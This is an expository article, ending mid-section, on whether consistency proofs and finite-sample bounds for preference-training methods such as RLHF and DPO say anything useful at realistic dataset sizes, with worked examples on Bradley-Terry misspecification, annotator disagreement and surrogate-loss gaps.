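# Asymptotic consistency guarantees for alignment methods at realistic preference dataset sizes

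## What a consistency guarantee says and how large preference datasets are

Large language models first learn to continue text, in the longest stage of their training. In a later stage, usually called preference training, developers adjust the model using judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. The model learns to give the kind of response people prefer without anyone having to write down what makes a response good. The judgments may come from paid annotators, ordinary users or other AI models. Preference training is one of the main tools of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want.

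Some preference training methods come with a proof of statistical consistency. Roughly, the proof shows that as the number of judgments goes to infinity, what the method learns converges to the preferences behind the judgments. Published datasets contain between a few thousand and a few tens of millions of judgments, while the response space is too large to list. The response space is the set of all token sequences a model could give as a response to a prompt, where a token is a word or a piece of one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible responses that are only ten tokens long. Whether a theorem about the limit is relevant to a dataset of 100,000 judgments depends on details other than consistency.

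### From comparisons to a trained model

A comparison is a judgment that one response to a prompt is better than another. Datasets store it as a triple of the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$. Some datasets use rankings or numerical ratings, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that pairs remain common because they are simple and fit well with probabilistic models of choice. The same text warns against treating such labels as ground truth. Annotators work under instructions and time pressure, they sometimes reward a confident answer that is wrong, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

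*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical way to collect comparisons. The developer gathers 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, samples four to eight responses to each from several models, and has three annotators judge each pair, at $2 to $5 per comparison. At that price, 100,000 comparisons cost $200,000 to $500,000. The guide's cheaper option is an AI judge, which costs a tenth as much and agrees with people 85 to 90% of the time.

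The number of comparisons in a dataset can overstate how much judging people did. In the procedure behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, a labeller ranks $K$ responses to one prompt, and the developers split the ranking into $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*). A ranking of nine responses then counts as 36 comparisons, although one person read nine texts.

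To learn from comparisons, a method needs an assumption about how the judgments arise. The most common one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and the chance of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

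Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a gap of 2 gives the higher-scored response an 88% chance and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so comparisons can never reveal absolute scores. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this preference model "does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic". Real preferences depart from it, sometimes in ways that change the result of training.

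Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley-Terry model in two steps. First the developer fits a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on differences in reward. The loss is small when the preferred response gets the higher score in most comparisons, and a confident mistake costs more than a hesitant one. In the second step the developer trains the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to each prompt. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the standard objective:

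$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first term rewards high-scoring responses. The second penalizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the model before preference training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

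Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. The trick is that the RLHF objective has an exact solution on paper,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it is a sum over the whole response space. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put that into the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula contains only a difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

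$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Suppose, for example, that 60% of people prefer the first of two responses. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap in reward is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.405. If the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability, the optimal policy favours the first by a factor of $e^{0.405/\beta}$, which is 1.5 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 58 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

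Both methods therefore minimize the same logistic loss, applied to the reward model's output in RLHF and to the scaled log-ratio in DPO. Classical theorems about logistic regression are thus a natural starting point for guarantees about either. Those theorems do not cover RLHF's further step, which trains the policy against the reward model. Raheja and Pochhi point out that a reward model fitted to finite data has to score whatever the policy produces during this step, and those responses may look unlike anything in the data.

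### Consistency, rates and bounds on one pair of responses

To define the statistical terms, suppose a developer collects $n$ labels by asking $n$ randomly chosen people which response in the same pair is better. The developer reports the share $\hat p$ who chose the first response, and the true share is 0.6.

Consistency means that for any margin, however small, the probability that $\hat p$ misses 0.6 by more than that margin goes to zero as $n$ goes to infinity. The law of large numbers guarantees this. The definition does not include any particular value of $n$.

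The rate of convergence is the speed at which the error shrinks as data accumulate. Here the standard deviation of $\hat p$ is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/n}$, or about $0.49/\sqrt{n}$, which comes to 4.9 percentage points at 100 labels and 0.49 points at 10,000. This is a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as much data cuts the error by a factor of ten. The size of the error also depends on the constant in front, which is 0.49 in this example and can be very large in others.

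A finite-sample bound limits the error at a stated number of labels. The standard tool for averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1 is Hoeffding's inequality:

$$P(\hat p \le p - t) \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

The majority is wrong or tied only if $\hat p$ is 0.5 or lower, an error of at least $t = 0.1$. This has probability at most $e^{-0.02n}$, which drops to 5% when $n = \ln(20)/0.02$. So about 150 labels are enough for the majority to be right with 95% confidence.

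The figure of 150 is an upper bound on the sample complexity, the number of data points needed to bring the error below a chosen level. A direct calculation with the binomial distribution shows that fewer than 70 labels are enough. Hoeffding's inequality gives a figure about twice as large because it uses only the independence and range of the values. Sample complexity also depends on the question and on facts the developer does not know in advance. If 51% of people preferred the first response instead of 60%, Hoeffding's inequality would give 15,000 labels, because the number grows with the inverse square of the margin over 50%. Estimating the 60% itself to within one percentage point, at the same confidence, would take about 18,400 labels by the same inequality.

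A bound is called vacuous when it is true but rules nothing out. For misses in either direction, Hoeffding's inequality has a factor of two in front, $2e^{-2nt^2}$, so with ten labels the bound on the probability of missing by ten points or more is 1.64. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous, and it remains so until the 35th label. The data can still be useful. Ten labels give the right majority 63% of the time, somewhat better than a coin toss, but the bound is too loose to show it. This matters when the method is a language model with billions of parameters, because the method may work well even though the proof fails to cover it.

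### Why consistency alone settles nothing about a dataset

Economists have proved consistency for preferences in about as general a form as one could ask for. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, consider an experimenter who offers a subject randomly drawn pairs of alternatives. The subject makes mistakes, but when he truly prefers one alternative he picks it more than half the time. The experimenter selects the preference that conflicts least with the observed choices. Under a mild condition, that near any two alternatives there are others between which the preference is strict, this estimate converges to the subject's true preference. The experimenter needs to know neither how often the subject errs nor how the pairs were sampled. It is an impressive theorem, and the consistency half of it concerns "sufficiently many" choices. (The three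 economists derive rates of convergence as a separate result.)

Consistency concerns only what happens as $n$ goes to infinity, so a consistent method stays consistent even if its output on all datasets below any chosen size is replaced with nonsense. For example, suppose an estimator outputs 0% regardless of the labels until there are a trillion of them, and outputs their average from then on. It is consistent, and even has the ordinary rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, because it is the ordinary average from the trillionth label onward. Yet on every published preference dataset, it would estimate that nobody prefers the first response.

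Nobody trains language models with the silly estimator. RLHF and DPO rest on maximum likelihood, which often behaves sensibly on samples much too small to approach its asymptotic limit. That may be a good reason to trust them, but it comes from experience with maximum likelihood or from finite-sample analysis. The consistency proof adds nothing to it, because the silly estimator is also consistent.

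Finite-sample bounds look like the cure, and they are, provided the constants come with them. Zhu and colleagues analyze a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the response. They show that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in the fitted weights, measured along the directions in which the data vary, is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

In the informal statement, $C$ is an unspecified constant, and the silly estimator satisfies a bound of the same form. Its error is never more than 1, and $10^6/\sqrt{n}$ is above 1 for every $n$ below a trillion, so "error at most $C/\sqrt{n}$, with 95% confidence" holds for it at every sample size if $C$ is a million. A bound can therefore hold for every $n$ and still be vacuous for every existing dataset. Whether it is informative at a given $n$ depends on the size of $C$ and $d$.

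A guarantee also has to specify which quantity converges. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to discard pairs on which fewer than 70% of annotators agree. With three annotators, a two-to-one vote is 67% agreement, so only unanimous pairs survive. On a pair where people favour the first response 60 to 40, three annotators are unanimous 28% of the time, and 77% of those unanimous votes favour the first response. With unlimited pairs of this kind, the share of filtered labels favouring the first response therefore converges to 77% instead of 60%. The procedure is consistent for identifying which response the majority prefers, but not for estimating the size of that majority.

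Zhu and colleagues found a more serious gap of this sort. The fitted reward converges in their setting, but for any number of comparisons there are cases where a policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expected reward. They recover a guarantee for the policy by lowering the estimated reward of responses that the data represent poorly.

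### How many comparisons there are

Datasets of direct human judgments tend to be small. MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses for its experiments, has 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. Each pair has four labels, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from crowdworkers, for a total of about 42,000 judgments. Around a quarter of these judgments are ties, which the experiments leave out. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces 6,858 comparisons of websites built by AI agents, each with the vote of the user who requested the site. Orca-DPO-pair, one of the earlier and more widely used datasets for DPO, is similar in size, with about 12,700 pairs, but its response pairs came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to *Preference Packing* (2026).

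Datasets of around 100,000 comparisons have more mixed sources. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses 106,000 comparisons from a site where users write a prompt, see two models' answers and vote. It also uses 82,100 comparisons for safety-related prompts, with human labels for both safety and helpfulness. A reward-model training set in *EnGRICH* (2026) has 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which have critiques derived from human ones. For *RightDiff* (2026), the researchers had an AI model re-annotate pairs from public datasets and dropped those where its label contradicted the existing one, which left about 109,000 pairs.

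The 200,000 preference pairs used to train the reasoning version of the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) had no human or AI labeller. For each prompt, the developers took one response from a 32-billion-parameter model and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and marked the larger model's response as preferred. DPO can train on such data with its usual loss. But if a consistency theorem applies here, the policy converges to one that reflects the contrast between the two models, and human preference enters only through the assumption that the larger model writes better answers.

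For datasets of more than a few hundred thousand comparisons, researchers mostly infer the comparisons instead of asking people for them. The Stanford Human Preferences set, which *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes, has 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, where a comment counts as preferred if it earned a higher score despite appearing later. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) paired answers from the StackExchange forums by their net votes and got about 15 million pairs. The votes reflect human opinions, but nobody asked the voters to compare the two answers. For fine-tuning on human preference data proper, the same team used sets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples.

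Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled SynPref-40M from public sources and believe it is the largest curated preference collection. It has 40 million pairs, of which 26 million passed their checks. The first stage of checking accumulated about one million pairs, with people and AI models both involved and AI models supplying many of the labels. AI models did the remaining checking without people. More than 99% of the collected pairs contain prompts or responses that a language model wrote.

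| Dataset | Pairs | Who did the labelling | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Webdev Preferences | 6,858 | People (site users) | *Interaction-as-a-Judge* |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | People, four labels per pair | *ResponseRank* |
| PKU safety comparisons | 82,100 | People | *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* |
| Arena conversations | 106,000 | People (site users) | *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* |
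| RightDiff pool | about 109,000 | Public labels that an AI model confirmed | *RightDiff* |
| Olmo 3 Think DPO data | 200,000 | Nobody: larger model preferred by construction | *Olmo 3* |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 385,000 | People, indirectly (Reddit votes) | *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* |
| WorldPM training data | about 15 million | People, indirectly (forum votes) | Wang and colleagues |
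| SynPref-40M | 40 million (26 million curated) | Mostly AI models | Liu and colleagues |

Three round numbers cover this range well enough for calculation: 10,000 comparisons for an academic set with human labels, 100,000 for an ordinary training set, and 40 million as a generous ceiling. The ceiling is generous because it includes pairs that Liu and colleagues initially discarded and because few of the labels are human. Companies also train on private data (Liu and colleagues mention one closed set of 2.4 million pairs), so larger collections may well exist.

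If all the comparisons in a dataset were between the same two responses, even the smallest of these sizes would be plenty. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate from 10,000 labels of the share of people who prefer the first response would be within 1.4 percentage points of the true share at 95% confidence. With 40 million labels, it would be within about 0.02 points. Actual datasets spread their labels over thousands of prompts, with one to four labels per pair. If 60% of people prefer one response in a pair, the majority of three labels is right 65% of the time. Four labels give the right majority 48% of the time, a tie 35% and the wrong majority 18%. If every pair in MultiPref were split 60 to 40, using 150 labels per pair to determine each majority preference separately would take about 1.6 million labels, while the dataset has 42,000.

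Reward models and DPO don't have to learn the preference for each pair separately, because a label on one pair also shifts the scores of other responses that the model represents similarly. The hope is that the number of comparisons required then depends on how many independent things the model has to learn about preferences, and hardly at all on the number of possible responses. The guarantee therefore relies on an assumption about what responses have in common, which has to hold for prompts and responses that no annotator has seen.

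## What the trained model converges to

The best reason to care about consistency is that more data reduces the random error in a trained model but not the gap between what the method converges to and the preferences it was meant to learn.

A wrong limit can matter even with few labels. For a pair that splits 60 to 40, the typical random error after $n$ labels is about $0.49/\sqrt{n}$. A limit that is off by five percentage points outweighs this error from about 100 labels onward, and a limit that is off by one point does so from about 2,400. Beyond that point, collecting more data mostly increases the developer's confidence in a wrong estimate.

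Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, hold this against RLHF and DPO: if people's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, more data need not bring the trained model closer to them. (Their alternative estimates a ratio of two response distributions and needs no preference model.) The proof takes three responses. Suppose people prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, each with the same probability $t$, which is not 50%. A Bradley-Terry fit would need

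$$r(a)-r(b) \;=\; r(b)-r(c) \;=\; r(c)-r(a) \;=\; \log\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The three differences add up to zero, so each must be zero, and then $t$ would have to be 50%. If $t$ is 90% and the dataset compares each pair equally often, the fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split on pairs where nine people in ten agree, however large the dataset.

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every person is rational. If three people rank the responses $abc$, $bca$ and $cab$, then $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, each by two votes to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores can reproduce all majority preferences if and only if there is no such cycle. It also shows that when three or more labellers each draw a random ranking from a fairly general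 family of distributions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But a single cycle among thousands of responses is enough to rule out a perfect fit, and if the three responses in it are equally dull, it barely affects users. The theorem therefore leaves open how much a developer loses.

### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers

If the preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fit still converges to something. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what it is. Suppose a share $\omega$ of labels favours the first response in a pair and the model predicts $p$. The expected logistic loss on that pair is

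$$-\omega\log p-(1-\omega)\log(1-p) \;=\; H(\omega)+\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,p),$$

where $H(\omega)$ is the entropy of the labels, which no model can change. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted split, and it is zero only if $p=\omega$. Averaged over the dataset, the loss is a constant plus the average divergence, with each pair weighted by how often the dataset compares it. In the limit, the fit is therefore the closest Bradley-Terry distribution to the true preferences on the pairs people actually compared. If the true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model can represent them, the fit recovers them on those pairs. Pairs that nobody compared have no weight at all.

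When the model is wrong, the fit depends heavily on the weights. In the cycle with $t$ at 60%, if the dataset hardly ever compares $c$ with $a$, the fit matches the other two pairs, with a score gap of 0.405 for each. The gaps add up, so the fit predicts that 69% of people prefer $a$ to $c$, although 60% actually prefer $c$ to $a$. If the dataset leaves out a different pair, a different response gets the highest score, even though the people and their preferences are the same.

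Pukdee and his coauthors also give a condition under which the Bradley-Terry model is certain to hold. Suppose that for each prompt the preferred response comes from one distribution $p_+$ and the rejected response comes independently from another, $p_-$. Then the Bradley-Terry model describes the labels exactly, with the score

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

Conversely, any preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model could have come from data of this kind. The condition can fail when someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two responses are then not independent.

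The Olmo 3 data, in which the larger model's response always counts as the preferred one, can meet the condition perfectly. If the developers sampled the two responses independently and kept every pair, a sufficiently flexible DPO policy converges to

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{large}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the limit raises the ratio between the two models to the tenth power. The estimate is consistent, but it converges to a target that exaggerates the differences between the large model and the small one, good or bad.

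Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of misspecification by training small neural networks on simulated comparisons among 16 items. One set of preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model. The other did not, but the first set was its closest Bradley-Terry distribution. With 128 comparisons, the average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 6.9 percentage points for the first set and 10.2 for the second. With 131,072 comparisons, the errors were 2.8 and 6.6 points. The misspecified model therefore needed about a thousand times as much data to be about as accurate as the well-specified one. The learned scores got close to the same target in both cases, as the theory predicts. However, the researchers chose how far the second set departed from the Bradley-Terry model, so the 6.6-point error is not an estimate of the error on real preferences.

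DPO can converge to the wrong policy even when people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The formula behind DPO describes the best of all possible distributions over responses, but a language model of a given size can represent only some of them. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), DPO then finds the reward function closest to the true one among those its policy class can express, with closeness again weighted by the number of comparisons for each pair. The resulting policy can reverse a preference or earn a lower average reward than the reference policy. In the same analysis, RLHF with a separate reward model never lowers the average reward.

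### When people disagree

Most disagreement between annotators probably comes from people wanting different things rather than from cyclic preferences. Even if each person follows a Bradley-Terry model, the population generally does not, because an average of logistic curves is not a logistic curve. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what DPO converges to in this case, adapting an earlier result about RLHF by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell.

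The answer involves the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. In its normalized form, the Borda count of a response is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to an alternative drawn at random from the responses in the dataset. At the minimum of the DPO loss, the derivative with respect to the score $h(y)$ of each response is zero, and this works out to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(h(y)-h(y'))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big].$$

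The right side is the Borda count of $y$. The left side is the win rate that the model predicts for $y$, and it increases with $h(y)$. A response with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher score. For DPO, the score is the scaled log-ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy, so training raises the probability of the responses with the highest Borda count by the largest factor.

A response's win rate depends on its opponents, so this limit depends on how the developer sampled the alternatives. Shirali and his coauthors give an example with two equally common types of people and three responses. The table shows each type's rewards and the Borda counts for three sampling schemes, all of which give $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal shares. A response drawn against itself counts as half a win.

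| Response | Reward, type A | Reward, type B | Average reward | Borda count, $y_3$ sampled 2% | Borda count, $y_3$ sampled 4% | Borda count, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 50.05% | 50.20% | 52.4% |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 50.14% | 50.18% | 50.7% |
| $y_3$ | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 45.3% | 45.4% | 46.8% |

$y_2$ has the highest average reward. It also has the highest Borda count as long as $y_3$ makes up less than about 3.7% of the sampled responses. Above that share, $y_1$ overtakes it, even though opinions of $y_1$ and $y_2$ haven't changed. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. Type B prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ by 6 points and type A prefers $y_1$ by 5, but both gaps produce a nearly certain vote, so the two types almost cancel out and comparisons with $y_3$ decide the ranking. If the labels are noisier, with all reward differences halved inside the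 logistic function, $y_2$ comes first even with equal sampling, because the curve is closer to a straight line over the relevant range.

The flip at 3.7% would be undetectable in practice because the Borda counts on either side of it differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Even the 1.7-point gap under equal sampling would take thousands of comparisons on the same prompt to detect, and real datasets have only a handful per prompt. At realistic dataset sizes, a wrong limit matters mainly when the same disagreement recurs across many prompts or when the gap in win rates is wide.

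Another of their examples has a wide gap. Nine people in ten prefer one response to another by half a point of reward, while the tenth finds it offensive and rates it 10.5 points lower than the other. The average reward is higher for the inoffensive response, but the offensive one wins 56% of comparisons. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 400 labels are enough to establish this majority with 95% confidence. Judged by average reward, DPO therefore reaches the wrong answer at ordinary sample sizes.

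To check whether real opinions behave like this, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents liked each answer option and computed Borda counts under different sampling distributions. In 306 questions, or 20%, some change in the sampling distribution altered the ranking, and in 136 it altered the top choice. Half of the questions that could change did so when less than 23% of the sampling probability shifted from some options to others. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, the Borda winner was an option that each of three political groups ranked second or third, and shifting 20% of the sampling probability put another option first. Survey questions have a few fixed options, so these percentages may not carry over to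 chat responses. They do suggest that dependence on sampling is fairly common, though most questions don't show it.

Comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to an added constant, and Shirali and his coauthors prove that only weighted sums of the types' rewards give a ranking unaffected by those constants. Weighting all people equally gives the average. However, the Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a reward gap from how consistently a person chooses, so someone who always picks the same side has more influence on the average than someone who wavers, whether or not they care more. Shirali and his coauthors treat the choice of aggregation, including whether to use the average, as partly a social and policy question.

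### Average reward and anonymous labels

A better loss function would not fix this, because the average reward cannot be learned from anonymous labels. Shirali and colleagues prove this by taking any population, multiplying everyone's rewards by a large number $\gamma$, and adding people who are indifferent between all responses until the original population makes up only a fraction $1/\gamma$ of the total. The average reward of every response stays the same. But as $\gamma$ grows, almost all labels come from indifferent people, so the data approach a series of coin tosses whatever the average rewards are. No algorithm can therefore work with a limited number of comparisons, because it would have to infer every possible ranking from the same coin tosses.

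The proof relies on rewards that can be arbitrarily large. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, keep every person's utility between 0 and 1 and study a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, for the worst possible population and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that on some population the method achieves half of the best achievable average utility.

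In their model, a person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(s(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $u$ is the person's utility and $s$ sets how decisive people are. (They write $\beta$ for $s$, but it has nothing to do with the penalty in DPO.) If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(s)=\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}.$$

The number $D(s)$ is the logistic curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope between zero and $s$, so it measures how much the curve bends. To prove the bound, Gölz and his coauthors construct a population where a small minority loves one response and the majority slightly prefers all the others. They balance the groups so that every pair of responses splits 50/50. The labels then carry no information about which response the minority loves, even though that response's average utility is $D(s)$ times that of the others.

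Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, RLHF and DPO both pick the response with the highest Borda count, and their distortion is at most $D(s)^2$.

| Decisiveness $s$ | Chance of choosing a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 | Lower limit for any method, $D(s)$ | Upper limit for RLHF and DPO without penalty, $D(s)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
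| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

If people choose fairly noisily, disagreement among them causes little loss even in the worst case. The loss grows when people are individually decisive but disagree with each other.

In practice, RLHF and DPO keep the policy close to the reference policy, which makes the worst case much worse. Suppose the dataset consists mostly of comparisons with a response $c$ that the reference policy almost never produces. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy keeps the trained policy from using $c$, so it chooses between $a$ and $b$, whose scores depend almost entirely on how often each beats $c$. Most people give $c$ a utility of 1, $a$ a utility of $1/s$ and $b$ zero, while a small minority cares only about $b$. With $s$ at 5, a minority of 2.3% is enough for $b$ to beat $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does. RLHF then favours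 $b$, although the average utility of $a$ is 8.5 times as high. With $s$ at 10, the same construction makes it about 640 times as high.

Such extreme cases depend on tiny differences in win rate, which a finite dataset would miss. A less extreme version is easier to detect. If $s$ is 5 and the minority is 5%, the average utility of $a$ is 3.8 times that of $b$, and about 1,300 comparisons of each with $c$ would be enough to put $b$ ahead with reasonable confidence. In practice, the condition to watch for is a mismatch between the responses in the dataset and those the reference policy produces, which is common when developers collect responses from several models. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the exponential loss can occur when all responses come from the reference policy. If the sampling of pairs is correlated, the distortion has no upper limit. Chatbot Arena, a site where users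 compare two models' answers, samples this way because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lower limit $D(s)$ in every setting considered, with or without the penalty. It fits no reward and instead looks for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy equally close to the reference. Its guarantee for finite data is less encouraging, because the error term becomes small only when $n$ is well above $1/\mu_{\min}^2$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the probability of sampling the rarest response. That quantity is 16 for four equally likely candidates and at least $10^{100}$ for a response space of $10^{50}$ sequences.

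### From a low loss to a correct ranking

A separate question is whether a model that nearly minimizes the loss also ranks responses correctly. The logistic loss is a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in for the ranking error, which is the share of comparisons where the model scores the wrong response higher. Developers cannot minimize the ranking error directly because the error on each comparison jumps between 0 and 1 as scores change.

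If the model can set the score difference of each pair freely, a nearly minimal loss does guarantee a good ranking. On a pair that splits 60 to 40, a model with the wrong order predicts at most 50% for the majority's choice. By the formula for the loss above, this costs at least $\mathrm{KL}(0.6\,\|\,0.5)$, about 0.020, more than the best prediction. Averaging over pairs gives

$$\text{excess ranking error}\le\sqrt{2\times\text{excess loss}},$$

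where "excess" means the amount above the best possible value. An excess loss of 0.02 allows up to 20 percentage points of extra ranking error, and getting this down to one point takes an excess loss of 0.00005. The guarantee is slow but real.

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that it can disappear when the model cannot set the differences freely. They look for any function $\Gamma$ such that, for every model in a class and every distribution of comparisons, the excess ranking error is at most $\Gamma$ applied to the excess loss, both measured against the best model in the class. (The general statement has two correction terms, which are zero in the proof.) They assume that $\Gamma$ never decreases and is continuous at zero, and that the class contains a model that scores everything 0 and, for any pair, a model that ranks it correctly. The decisive assumption is what they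 call equicontinuity: for any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a pair of different responses whose scores differ by less than $\varepsilon$ under every model in the class. The DPO loss is $\Phi(u)=\log(1+e^{-\beta u})$, where $u$ is the score difference in favour of the preferred response. The proof has five steps.

1. Choose $\varepsilon$ and a pair $y,y'$ that no model separates by $\varepsilon$ or more. Let the data consist of this pair alone, with everyone preferring $y'$.
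2. Some model in the class ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest ranking error is 0.
3. The model that scores everything 0 produces a tie. Mohri and Zhong count a tie as a vote for $y$, so its ranking error is 1.
4. The loss of this model is $\Phi(0)$. No model has a loss below $\Phi(\varepsilon)$, because none separates the pair by more than $\varepsilon$. The excess loss is therefore at most $\Phi(0)-\Phi(\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\beta\varepsilon/2$.
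5. The bound requires $1\le\Gamma(\Phi(0)-\Phi(\varepsilon))$. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, so does the excess loss, which forces $\Gamma(0)\ge1$. Since $\Gamma$ never decreases, it is at least 1 everywhere.

A ranking error can never exceed 1, so every such bound is vacuous. The proof does not depend on how ties are treated, because the class also contains a model that puts $y$ strictly ahead. That model's excess loss is at most $\Phi(-\varepsilon)-\Phi(\varepsilon)=\beta\varepsilon$, which also goes to zero.

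### Margins and SA-DPO

The last calculation suggests requiring every model in the class to separate every pair by at least a margin $\gamma$, so that a wrong ranking cannot add arbitrarily little loss. Mohri and Zhong prove that the excess ranking error is then at most the excess loss divided by $\beta\gamma$, again up to the correction terms. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a margin of 1, an excess loss of 0.01 allows at most 10 percentage points of excess ranking error.

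No ordinary neural network satisfies this condition. If a model scores $y$ above $y'$ for one prompt and below it for another, and its scores vary continuously between the two prompts, the difference must be zero somewhere between them. Mohri and Zhong therefore put the margin into the loss and train on $\Phi(u-\gamma)$, which keeps pushing the scores apart after they are in the right order. The bound for this loss has an extra term for pairs that the model cannot separate by the full margin. On the pair from the proof, this term is close to 1 (about 0.99 when $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01). The new bound is therefore just as vacuous on that pair, and the margin helps only where the model can separate the responses.

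A fixed margin also demands a clear preference between two responses that mean the same thing. Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), the method that Mohri and Zhong propose, makes the margin proportional to a distance $\Delta(y,y')$ between the responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SA-DPO}}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi(y^-\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\tau\,\Delta(y^+,y^-)\right)\right].$$

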